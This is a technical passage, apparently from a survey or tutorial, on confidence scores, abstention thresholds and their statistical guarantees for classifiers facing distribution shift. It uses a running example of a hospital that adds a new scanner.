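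### Why softmax confidence can rise far from the training data

Doubling the logits from (4, 1, 0) to (8, 2, 0) raises the maximum softmax probability (MSP) from 0.936 to 0.997. The predicted class stays the same, but softmax depends on the differences between logits, and doubling widens the gap between the top two from 3 to 6. Tripling the original logits raises the MSP to 0.9999.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that moving away from the training data has this effect in a large class of networks. A ReLU is a common building block that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant.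 Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on,

$$\ell(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a,$$

where $V$ and $a$ are fixed. The differences between logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and the MSP tends to 1. The proof covers almost every starting point $x$, provided that no region has identical weights for two classes.

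Dividing the logits by a constant only delays the rise in confidence, because the logits keep growing. A rejection threshold below 1 doesn't help either, because the confidence eventually exceeds it.

Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Pixel values are bounded, so a scan or camera image cannot be multiplied by an ever larger number. The theorem still shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes them less confident far from their training data. Some other designs do become less confident there, such as radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bell-shaped functions centred on the training inputs. Far from all of those inputs, the logits approach zero and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$.

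Networks can also be designed to have low confidence far from their training data. Hein and colleagues trained networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability provably dominates far from the data. Neither method guarantees much about images from a new scanner, which are still close to the training data compared with noise.

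On realistic shifts, confidence often falls. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied eight datasets with shifts such as corrupted photographs and sketches of familiar objects. Except on adversarial images, the more a test set differed from the training data, the closer the predictions came to the best constant guess, which is the prediction that minimises the training loss if the network ignores the image. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data. They attribute the trend to the size of the features. Features of familiar images line up with the directions that the next layer's weights amplify, while those of unfamiliar images align less with them and shrink from layer to layer, until the network's built-in constants dominate the logits.

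This helps to explain why MSP is a useful score under shift, but a network that returns to the class frequencies can still be confident. If 99% of the training scans in a screening programme are healthy, a network that ignores the image will call every scan healthy with 99% confidence. Even when the trend holds across a whole dataset, a network can also make confident mistakes on individual images, such as the striped textures that Li and colleagues tested.

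### Comparing the predictions of several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks, often five, that developers train from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout imitates this with one network by switching off random parts of it and running the same image through several times. Either way, one averages the class probabilities and computes the MSP or the entropy of the average. The entropy then splits into two parts:

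$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I.$$

Here $p_m$ is the prediction of network (or run) $m$, $\bar p$ is the average of all $M$ predictions, and $I$ is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network. $I$ is zero when the networks give the same probabilities and grows as their predictions diverge.

Suppose two networks both output probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) for a blurred scan. The entropy of their average is 0.69 and the mutual information $I$ is 0. For an unusual but sharp scan, one network outputs (0.95, 0.05) and the other (0.05, 0.95). The average and its entropy are the same as before, but $I$ is now 0.49. Mutual information is useful for OOD detection because ambiguity alone does not raise it. It would be a poor choice as the only score for failure detection, because the blurred scan would get the best possible score even though its predicted label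 is no better than a guess.

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as one network. Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra training if the network already uses dropout, but each extra run takes as much computation as a normal prediction. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot compared an ensemble of five with plain MSP, MSP after temperature scaling, and a training method that relabels uncertain examples. The ensemble came closest to a perfect ranking with all three network designs they tried.

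Networks trained on the same data can share a mistake, however, and then their agreement looks like confidence. Li and colleagues argue that more training data makes this problem worse for OOD detection, because only a narrow range of networks fits a large set of familiar data well, so the networks agree even on inputs unlike their training data. They trained a Bayesian final layer, which represents many possible classifiers at once, on fixed features to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary classifier. A hospital that adds more scans from its old machine should therefore not expect its ensemble to get better at flagging scans from a new one.

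### Distance in feature space

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class of training images. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, give the usual recipe. For each class $c$, average the features of its training images to get a mean $\mu_c$. Then compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which describes how features spread around their class means. The score is

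$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

$\Sigma^{-1}$ scales the distance relative to the features' normal spread. If their variance is 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, moving two units from the mean gives a squared distance of 1 along the first axis and 16 along the second.

A nearest-neighbour score uses the distance from $z$ to the $k$-th closest training image instead. It does not assume that each class forms a single cluster, but the system must store and search the training features. Storing 1,024 features for each of a million images takes about 4 GB, while the means and covariance matrix for 1,000 classes take about 8 MB.

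Distance scores can detect changes that logit scores miss. *CORE* (2026) points out that logits reflect only the part of the features that the final layer uses, so every score based on logits misses an OOD image whose logits are confident. But a change in the part that the final layer doesn't use is often harmless. Suppose a new scanner shifts all features in a direction that the final layer's weight matrix $W$ maps to zero. The logits and labels stay the same but the distance grows, so the rule rejects readings that are as accurate as before.

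Distance also doesn't account for the boundary between classes. For example, two equally common classes might have means of 0 and 4 on a single feature, each with a variance of 1. An image at 2 is halfway between them, so any label for it is a guess, and its squared distance to the nearest mean is 4. An image at −2.5 almost certainly belongs to the class centred on 0 if it belongs to either, but its squared distance is 6.25. A distance rule would reject the image at −2.5 first, which would be right only if that image came from neither class.

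The opposite failure occurs when the network maps an OOD input onto a known class, as Li and colleagues' classifier did when it represented dogs almost as cats. Distances between features then cannot identify the input as OOD.

How well a distance score works also depends heavily on the network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports that the same detector can work on one pretrained model and fail on another. Müller and Hein tested the Mahalanobis score on a set of images from new classes. Its FPR@95 (the share of OOD images accepted) was 58.2% with a SwinV2 network and 31.3% with a ViT network, although SwinV2 classified images more accurately (87.1% against 84.5%).

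They trace the problem to the length of the feature vector. In SwinV2 it varied far more than the method assumes, and images with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not. Many of the OOD images had short vectors, so they were mistaken for familiar ones. This also explains why some Mahalanobis detectors treat a plain black image, which hardly activates the network, as familiar. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 before computing the means and covariance consistently improved detection across 44 networks.

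A closer fit to the training data does not guarantee better detection. As Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike, the model fit the in-distribution features less and less well, but its OOD detection steadily improved.

Distance scores also depend on the sample of images used to estimate the means and covariance. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) finds that the Mahalanobis score for a given input varies between samples of the same size by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_c}$, where $n_c$ is the number of reference images per class. The variation is ten times as large with 20 images per class as with 2,000, so the method is least stable for hospitals with few reference images of each disease.

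### Scores that developers train

ConfidNet's second network learns from labeled data to predict $p_y$, the probability that the classifier gives to the true class $y$. After training, the network's estimate of $p_y$ serves as the confidence score.

Deep Gamblers adds an output $p_{\text{abstain}}$ next to the class probabilities and trains the whole network to maximise

$$\log\left(o\,p_y + p_{\text{abstain}}\right).$$

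The idea comes from betting. A bet on the right class returns $o$ times its value, a bet on a wrong class is lost, and the network can keep part of its money by abstaining. A larger $o$ makes the network bet more.

SelectiveNet trains the selection function together with the classifier. Its selection output $g(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, and the main part of its loss is

$$\frac{\sum_i g(x_i)\,L(f(x_i),y_i)}{\sum_i g(x_i)} + \lambda \max(0,\,c-\phi)^2.$$

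The fraction is the average loss on accepted images. The second term, weighted by a constant $\lambda$, penalises the network when its coverage $\phi$ drops below a target $c$, because otherwise it could lower its loss by accepting almost no images.

All three add little computation to each prediction, but Deep Gamblers and SelectiveNet require retraining the classifier. The learned selection may not justify the retraining. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes earlier work that trained networks with these two methods, discarded the selection output and ranked predictions by MSP. This hybrid did better than the learned selection, which suggests that much of the benefit came from how the training changed the classifier.

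Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If its predictions on unfamiliar images return to the best constant guess, the network should abstain. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5 on average, so abstaining is better. But if one class makes up more than 80% of the training data, as in many medical datasets, always choosing that class earns more than abstaining, so the network would choose it on unfamiliar images instead of abstaining.

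Rabanser and Papernot offer a check that takes little computation for whether a learned score could help. They trained a small network on held-out data to predict from the features whether the classifier would be wrong, and compared its predictions with the classifier's confidence (MSP). On CIFAR-10, the network was barely better than MSP. On CIFAR-100, and even more on a dataset of 196 car models, it predicted errors clearly better. It could not improve much on an ensemble on any of the three datasets. Because the check uses familiar data, a learned score that passes it may still fail on a new scanner, where the errors can look different.

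### What separates a score from a perfect ranking

Even the best possible score falls short of the ideal curve from the previous section, on which every error ranks last. Suppose a classifier has a 98% chance of being right on each scan in one half of its data and an 82% chance on each scan in the other half, or 90% overall. At 50% coverage, the ideal curve reaches 100% accuracy, a score that ranks the easier half first reaches 98%, and a random score reaches 90%. Better ranking could therefore recover 8 of the 10 percentage points between the random score and the ideal curve. Recovering the other 2 would require information that the classifier lacks.

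Rabanser and Papernot generalise this in their decomposition. For the gap $\hat\Delta(c)$ that one measures at coverage $c$ on $n$ test images,

$$\hat\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{noise}} + \varepsilon_{\text{capacity}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{data}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}}.$$

In the table, $r(x)$ is the probability that the classifier's label for $x$ is right, and $m(x)$ is the same probability for the best possible classifier. $A$ is the set of accepted images, and $A^*$ is the set that a perfect ranking by $r(x)$ would accept.

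| Term | Size | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | $E[1-m(X)\mid A]$ | Images that show more of the evidence, more reliable labels |
| Model capacity | $E[m(X)-r(X)\mid A]$ | A larger or better pretrained network |
| Ranking error | $E[r(X)\mid A^*]-E[r(X)\mid A]$ | A better score, for example from an ensemble |
| Finite data | proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ | More labelled test images |
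| Shift and imperfect training | no single formula | Adaptation to the new data, better optimisation |

(The capacity term here follows the paper's description in words. Its printed formula compares $r(x)$ with the probability that the label is 1, which would penalise a perfect classifier for correctly answering 0.)

The terms overlap because a poor ranking lets difficult images into the accepted set, which also raises the noise and capacity terms. Their sum is therefore an upper limit, and the decomposition is more useful as a list of possible causes than as an exact account.

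The experiments show the effects of the separate causes. Larger networks had smaller gaps on CIFAR-100, and the gap was larger for images whose labels people disagreed about. When a language model answered multiple-choice questions, its excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. The gap also widened as the researchers corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, and it appeared on tissue slides from a different hospital system.

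### Why temperature scaling seldom changes the order

Temperature scaling is the most common form of probability calibration. It divides all logits by a number $T$, which developers choose on labelled data so that confidence matches accuracy. With $T=2$, logits of (8, 2, 0) become (4, 1, 0), and the MSP drops from 0.997 to 0.936. Confidence drops for other images as well, so their ranking may not change.

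With two classes it cannot change. The MSP is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the larger and the smaller logit. For any $T$, the image with the larger difference has the higher confidence.

With three classes, temperature scaling can change the order in which MSP ranks images, as Rabanser and Papernot show with an example. At $T=1$, logits of (−2, −3, −3) give an MSP of 0.576 and logits of (0, −0.1, −3) give 0.512. At $T=3$, the values are 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses the order. A higher temperature gives more weight to classes with low logits, and this lowers the MSP of the (−2, −3, −3) image more because both of its other classes have logits moderately below the top one. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) states that temperature scaling leaves the MSP ranking unchanged, which is strictly true only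 for two classes.

The order of two images reverses whenever a temperature at which they have equal confidence lies between 1 and the chosen $T$. Such reversals can therefore happen more often than Rabanser and Papernot suggest when they argue that equal confidence occurs only at isolated temperatures. Their measurements on CIFAR-100 are more convincing. Temperature scaling clearly improved the calibration of all three network designs but left the gap to a perfect ranking almost unchanged. They also cite earlier studies in which it improved the ranking slightly.

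Other calibration methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces every confidence in a range with one value. If all scores between 0.9 and 1 become 0.95, a threshold can no longer separate a prediction at 0.99 from one at 0.91. For a good classifier, most predictions may fall in that range.

In the hospital example, confidence needs to be lower on the new scanner's images relative to the old scanner's. A single temperature $T$, fitted on the old scanner's images and applied to both machines, also cannot make that adjustment.

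### Scores for vision-language models

A vision-language model processes images and text together. Some of these models choose among given labels, while others write free text such as a caption. A caption has no fixed list of alternatives, so there is no softmax over all possible answers. Many of these models also give users access only to the output.

*Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes the score with a separate model, which turns the image into a vector $v$ and the answer into a vector $w$. The cosine of the angle between these vectors measures how well the image and answer match. The method needs no training and no access to the original model. But the raw cosine is unreliable, because vectors for the same concept vary a lot and typical cosine values differ between classes.

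They make two changes. The first replaces the image's vector with a weighted average of text vectors from similar images in a reference collection, which evens out some of the variation. The second compares the answer $y$ with a set of alternatives:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{e^{\cos(\tilde v,\,w_y)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\tilde v,\,w_k)/\tau}}.$$

Here $\tilde v$ is the averaged vector, $w_k$ is the vector of alternative $k$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. In classification, the alternatives are the other labels. For captions, they are false versions that the system generates by swapping the nouns.

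On photographs of pets, the new score lowered AURC to 0.114, from 0.169 with the raw cosine. The same model made the predictions in both cases, so the difference comes from the ranking alone. AURC also depended heavily on the reference collection. It was 0.076 with pet images from the same dataset's training split but 0.228 with flower images, which is much worse than using no collection. A hospital would therefore need reference images that resemble its own.

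Comparing alternatives also reintroduces a weakness of softmax, because the score depends only on the differences between cosines. Cosines of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 for one image give exactly the same score as 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05 for another. The raw cosine would at least have shown that none of the labels fits the second image well.

### Matching the score to the access, budget and expected shift

| Score | What it needs | Cost per image | Where it suits best |
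|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, entropy | Class probabilities | One pass | Errors on familiar data and under mild shift |
| Energy | Logits | One pass | New classes, if the level of the logits drops on them |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A network with dropout | Several passes | Errors, when training more networks is too expensive |
| Ensemble | Several trained networks | One pass per network | Errors, when the budget allows |
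| Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour | Features and reference images | One pass, plus a distance or search | Stray inputs and images of a very different kind |
| ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers, SelectiveNet | Labelled data, often retraining | About one pass | Errors that the features predict better than MSP does |
| Image-text similarity | The answer and an external model | Extra encoding, sometimes a search | Closed models and free-text answers |

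MSP is the natural starting point for a hospital that can see class probabilities, and another score is worth using only if it does better on that hospital's own errors. Among the alternatives, ensembles have the strongest evidence for catching more errors on familiar data. A vehicle may lack the computing power to run an ensemble of five networks on every camera frame, which favours a single network with a logit score and perhaps a distance score on its features.

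A distance score is likely to cause many false alarms if the expected problem is a new scanner that leaves most readings correct, so it is better reserved for stray inputs such as the knee X-ray.

Attempts to cover both problems by combining a logit score with a distance score have had mixed results. Li and colleagues added normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores, which improved detection of texture images for some networks but had no clear advantage on other OOD sets. *VOLTA* reports that SIRC, a method by Xia and Bouganis that adjusts a softmax score with further information about the input, matched or beat MSP across various OOD datasets and networks. A simpler arrangement is to keep the scores separate, using a distance threshold loose enough to reject only extreme outliers and MSP to rank everything else. This limits false alarms from harmless changes, but a confident error on an ordinary-looking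 scan still passes both checks.

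## Setting the threshold, and what its guarantee covers

A confidence score only ranks predictions, so someone has to choose the score below which the classifier abstains. A hospital can base this threshold on the consequences of errors and the burden of reviews, on how many reviews its radiologists have time for, or on the highest error rate it will tolerate among accepted scans. The last option can come with a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee holds only while incoming scans resemble those used to establish it.

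### Chow's rule: a threshold from costs

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, describe Chow's original model, in which a wrong prediction has a cost and abstaining always costs a fixed amount $\alpha$. Let a wrong label cost 1 and a right one nothing, and let $s(x)$ be the probability that the classifier's label for $x$ is right. The expected cost per input is

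$$E\big[g(X)\,(1-s(X)) + (1-g(X))\,\alpha\big].$$

The decision about one input does not change the cost of any other, so the total is lowest when every input gets the cheaper option. Accepting $x$ costs $1-s(x)$ on average and rejecting it costs $\alpha$. The best rule therefore accepts when

$$s(x) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Under Chow's rule, a classifier abstains when the probability of its most probable class is below $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a misreading costs the hospital 1,000 euros and a review costs 50, then $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.95. With $K$ classes, the most probable one has a probability of at least $1/K$, so abstaining never lowers the expected cost once $\alpha$ exceeds $1-1/K$. For a choice between benign and malignant, this happens when a review costs more than half as much as an error.

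The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 100, a false cancer diagnosis 5 and a review 2, and let $q$ be the probability that a lesion is malignant. The expected loss is $100q$ for answering "benign" and $5(1-q)$ for answering "malignant". Review has the lowest expected loss when $q$ is between 0.02 and 0.6, so the classifier should send lesions in that range to a radiologist, and answer "benign" below it and "malignant" above it. A lesion with $q=0.05$ then goes to review although its MSP is 0.95, while one with $q=0.65$ is classified as malignant with an MSP of only 0.65, so a single threshold on the MSP cannot reproduce this rule.

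Chow's rule needs probabilities that are correct for each image, while ranking images needs only the order of their probabilities. Doubling an image's logits can raise its MSP above a threshold of 0.95 without adding any evidence about its label.

A new scanner can make those probabilities wrong. In the running example, the original rule accepts 30 misread scans from the new machine and sends 90 scans to review. If a review counts as a tenth of an error, the total loss is 30 + 9 = 39, compared with 20 for reviewing all 200 scans. With correct probabilities, Chow's rule would send nearly all of them to review, because about 30% are misread and the score gives almost no information about which ones.

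It can also be hard to assign a penalty to abstaining. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that disengages, and they prefer to start from a tolerated error rate.

### A threshold from reviewing capacity

If radiologists can read 15% of scans, the hospital can sort recent scores and put the threshold at the 15th percentile. This requires no labels, and the hospital can use current scans, including those from the new scanner. The daily workload will still vary. With 100 scans a day, rejections average 15, but by chance alone they exceed 20 on about one day in fifteen, so the department needs some spare capacity.

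This method sets coverage but doesn't control selective risk. In the running example, the threshold rejects 7.5% of scans from the familiar machine. Once the new machine supplies a fifth of all scans, the same threshold rejects 15%, doubling the radiologists' workload. If the hospital then lowers the threshold to get back to 7.5%, it accepts less certain predictions just when the classifier is making more errors. A daily quota, such as rejecting the 15% least confident scans each day, doesn't control selective risk either. It also keeps the rejection rate constant, so staff won't see a rise that might have alerted them.

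### Certifying a risk limit

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method computes a threshold from a tolerated selective risk $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$ that the certificate is wrong.

1. Take a calibration set of scans that played no part in training the classifier or building the score.
2. Pick a candidate threshold and count the calibration scans it accepts, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
3. Find the error rate $b$ that solves
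$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, try a threshold that accepts more scans. Otherwise, try one that accepts fewer.

The left side of the equation is the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer among $n$ accepted scans when the true error rate is $b$. If the true rate were above $b$, the probability of so few errors would be below $\delta$. So $b$ is an upper bound on the true selective risk that fails for at most a fraction $\delta$ of the calibration sets the hospital could have drawn.

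Suppose the 800 familiar scans are the calibration set and the hospital chose its threshold beforehand. The rule accepts 740 scans with 15 errors, an observed selective risk of 2.0%. With $\delta=0.05$, the equation gives $b\approx3.1\%$, so the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the selective risk on scans from the familiar machine is below 3.1%. The bound has to exceed the observed 2.0% because a classifier with a somewhat higher true error rate could easily have made only 15 errors on this sample.

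Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv search by repeated halving, which takes about $\log_2 m$ steps for $m$ calibration scans, and they divide $\delta$ by the number of steps. With 800 scans there are 10 steps, each at $\delta=0.005$, and the bound for 15 errors in 740 rises to 3.8%.

Their proof sketch treats every threshold as fixed in advance, but from the second step on, the search uses the labels to pick the next one. Choosing a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the labels, and dividing $\delta$ by the length of the whole list, avoids this problem but loosens the bound.

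On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv calibrated with about 5,000 images and $\delta=0.001$. For a limit of 1%, the rule accepted 78.6% of a separate test set with an error rate of 0.92%, and the test error rate stayed below the stated bound for all six limits they tried. But the stated bounds look too tight. At the 1% limit, about 31 of the 3,911 accepted calibration images were misclassified. For those counts, the formula gives a bound of about 1.3% at $\delta=0.001$, even without dividing $\delta$, but the paper reports 0.99%. The theorem does not depend on these figures, but guaranteeing a 1% limit with 99.9% confidence would probably have required lower coverage.

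Later methods offer different guarantees. Gogulapati notes that Learn then Test treats choosing a rule as multiple hypothesis testing. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the limit. If the limit were 4% and the true risk were equal to it, the probability of 15 or fewer errors in 740 would be about 0.002, so the hospital could reject the hypothesis and use the threshold. If the hospital tests candidates in an order fixed beforehand, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure, it does not need to divide $\delta$ among them.

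Conformal risk control limits an average instead. It suits losses that can only grow as the rule accepts more, such as the share of all scans that are both wrong and accepted. Selective risk need not behave that way, because accepting more right predictions can lower it. With $m$ calibration scans, the method chooses the loosest threshold for which

$$\frac{(\text{accepted errors})+1}{m+1}\le r^*.$$

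With 800 scans and a limit of 2%, this allows 15 accepted errors. The rate of accepted errors is guaranteed to be at most 2% on average over possible calibration sets, but a particular calibration set may give a threshold with a higher rate. The 2% is a share of all scans, including those sent to a radiologist.

### How many labels a certificate needs

Finding no errors in a small number of accepted calibration scans is only weak evidence of a low error rate. The table gives the number of accepted calibration scans needed for a 95% certificate at one fixed threshold.

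| Risk limit | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Certifying an error rate for a rare class takes many more labels. To certify that the classifier misreads at most 5% of the malignant lesions it accepts, a clinic needs at least 59 accepted malignant lesions with no errors. If one lesion in twenty is malignant, that means labelling about 1,200 lesions.

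Gogulapati's ShiftGuard experiment shows the effect of a small label budget. He fixed 315 combinations of score, threshold and budget in advance and required all the bounds to hold together with 95% confidence. At a 5% limit, he could use the entropy score to certify a rule that accepted 70.8% of test images with 250 calibration labels, 80.6% with 500 and 84.8% with 1,000. With a distance score and 250 labels, he could not certify any rule.

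Because $\delta=0.05$ is divided by 315, a threshold must accept at least 171 images to meet the 5% limit, even if it makes no errors on them. With only 250 labels, a score that ranks even a few errors among its most trusted predictions will therefore fail. The coverage figures come from a single-author preprint that used one training seed and unshifted CIFAR-10 images, so they may not carry over to other classifiers or to shifted data.

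### When the data change after certification

Suppose the hospital certifies on the familiar scanner that its rule has a selective risk of at most 3.1%, and then adds the new machine. The selective risk is 5.3% on the mixed stream and 27.3% on scans from the new machine.

The calculation was correct, but the equation assumes that calibration scans and later scans are independent draws from the same distribution, and the new scanner breaks that assumption. Choosing a smaller $\delta$ would not have helped, because $\delta$ accounts only for chance variation in the sample drawn from the old distribution. More calibration scans from the old scanner would make the bound tighter but less accurate for the new one.

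Calibrating on the mixed stream is better, but the guarantee still depends on the mix. With 45 errors in 850 accepted scans, the 95% upper bound on selective risk is 6.7%. This bound applies when the new machine supplies a fifth of the scans. If its share rises to half, the selective risk becomes 11.4%.

Real data show similar differences between groups. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten datasets with changes in hospital, camera, region or time. In one, a model that classified land use from satellite images was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% from Africa, so a certificate for a mixture of the two would be valid only for that mixture. Standard training gave substantially lower performance on the shifted data in all ten datasets. However, Koh and colleagues chose the datasets for this reason and left out others in which a change of place or time made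 little difference, including one on recognising objects from vehicles in new locations. A change of distribution therefore removes the basis of a certificate even when it does not raise the error rate.

### What theory allows when the new data can be anything

No method can guarantee accuracy on arbitrary new inputs without abstaining. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Beyond Perturbations* that if every training example is a copy of one image, the training data do not determine the label of any other image. Even a well-trained classifier can be given nothing but copies of one image that it misclassifies. Kalai and Kanade note that abstention is unnecessary if no kind of input is more than a fixed number of times as common in the new data as in the old. If that number is 10, an error rate of 1% can rise to at most 10%.

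A rejection rule chosen before the new data arrive cannot solve the problem either. If it accepts even one image that the classifier misclassifies, the selective risk on a stream of copies of that image is 100%. The system therefore has to use the unlabeled new inputs to decide which to reject. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 in lung scans. Individually, the new scans may not look unusual compared with the earlier scans the classifier was trained on, but a dense cluster of similar new scans is suspicious.

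They call their version of the problem PQ learning, where $P$ is the old distribution of inputs and $Q$ the new one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner must achieve

$$P_P(\text{rejected}) + P_Q(\text{wrong and accepted}) \le \varepsilon.$$

The condition measures errors on the new inputs but rejections on the old ones. In general, no useful limit on rejections of new inputs is possible, because inputs that have nothing in common with the training data may all need review.

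The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier $h$. It then searches for another classifier of the same type that agrees with $h$ on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs not yet rejected, and rejects the inputs on which the two disagree. It repeats this until it finds no such classifier. The guarantee holds because the true labelling rule is among the classifiers it searches and agrees with $h$ on all the training data. If $h$ still made many errors on the accepted new inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the search would not have stopped.

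The assumptions are strong. The true labelling rule must be the same for old and new data, and it must belong to a known class of functions with a limited VC dimension $d$, a measure of how complicated the functions can be. Rejectron also needs as many unlabelled new inputs as labelled old ones, $n$ of each, and a way to find the best-fitting classifier in the class. Under these conditions, the rate of accepted errors on the new data is at most

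$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

A linear classifier with ten features has $d=11$. With 10,000 examples of each kind and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 60%, and reaching 7% takes a million of each. Image networks are far more complicated, so their bounds are too loose to be useful at realistic sample sizes. Part of this difficulty is unavoidable, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can in general beat a rate proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of $\eta$ instead of zero on both old and new data, errors and rejections together can be as high as a multiple of $\sqrt{\eta}$ whatever the method.

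Kalai and Kanade get a better bound by returning to Chow's costs. Their algorithm considers every classifier that fits the training labels and chooses the abstentions with the lowest cost in the worst case. Under the same assumptions about the labelling rule and the unlabelled inputs, the expected cost per new input is at most

$$\alpha\,\lVert P-Q\rVert_{TV}+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}.$$

The total variation distance $\lVert P-Q\rVert_{TV}$ is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they do not overlap. For the linear classifier with 10,000 examples, the last term is about 0.03.

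For a new scanner, the other term matters more. If anyone can tell from the images which machine produced them, the distance is close to 1 and the bound is about $\alpha$. The hospital could guarantee that loss without an algorithm by sending every new scan to a radiologist. The method may do better in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee it in this case.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject the whole new dataset instead of single inputs. The learner receives labelled old data and unlabelled new data, and either rejects the new data or returns a classifier with a low error rate on it. It must accept, with high probability, when the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones. One of their tests compares the averages, variances and higher moments of the old and new inputs.

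This needs no assumption about how the new inputs are distributed, but it needs strong assumptions about the training inputs and the labelling rule. The efficient algorithms cover simple rules, such as linear boundaries and decision trees, with training inputs that follow a standard distribution, such as a multivariate Gaussian. Medical images meet neither condition. For some other families of rules, including convex sets, the running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

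### Limits on detecting OOD inputs

Recognising OOD inputs from familiar data alone is a separate problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether an algorithm, given enough training data, can come arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every pair of familiar and OOD distributions in a given collection. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that this is impossible if the collection includes all pairs. One obstacle is that familiar and OOD inputs can look the same. The best decision then depends on how common OOD inputs are, which cannot be learned from the training data.

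Even without the overlap, detection remains unlearnable under three assumptions made in the 2024 paper, because OOD inputs might lie in any gap between the training examples. The assumptions are that the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension, as neural networks of a fixed size typically do, that some detector in the class can flag any given input, and that the detectors can accept unlimited numbers of distinct inputs.

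Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection is still not learnable in general when detectors are unrestricted, even if the amount of training data may depend on the distribution. It becomes learnable if OOD inputs lie at least a known minimum distance from familiar ones, or if the two do not overlap and one of them has a smoothly varying density. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, a single sample size works for all such distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that practical detectors succeed because benchmark data have properties like these.

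A hospital cannot check such an assumption for a disease that nobody has seen yet. A new disease may be easy to detect if its scans look very different from all familiar ones, but the hospital cannot confirm this from the training data. The impossibility results concern separating OOD inputs from familiar ones, so they do not rule out catching many of the classifier's errors.

### Why the inputs cannot reveal every change

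PQ learning assumes that the correct label for a given input stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this assumption may fail for illegal images, because a change in the law can change a picture's correct label. The same problem arises when health centres use different grading scales or mapping agencies define forest differently.

If the labels change but the distribution of inputs does not, no score computed from the input can detect the change. Suppose two clinics receive images from the same distribution but label some of them differently. A fixed score $\kappa(x)$ gives an image the same value at either clinic, so the scores have the same distribution at both, and any given threshold gives the same coverage at both. Any other statistic of the images, such as average brightness or distance from the training data, also has the same distribution at both clinics, so collecting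 more unlabelled images would not help.

The selective risk can still change a great deal. Let $r$ be the selective risk under the old labels, and let $q$ be the share of accepted images that the two clinics label differently. The classifier gives each of these images one label, which must be wrong by at least one clinic's standard. The two selective risks therefore add up to at least $q$, so the new one is at least $q-r$.

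In the forest example, suppose the two agencies label 8% of the accepted satellite images differently, and the classifier has a selective risk of 2% under the first agency's labels. Under the second agency's labels, the scores and accepted images are the same, but the risk is at least 6%. The certificate based on the first agency's labels does not account for this increase.

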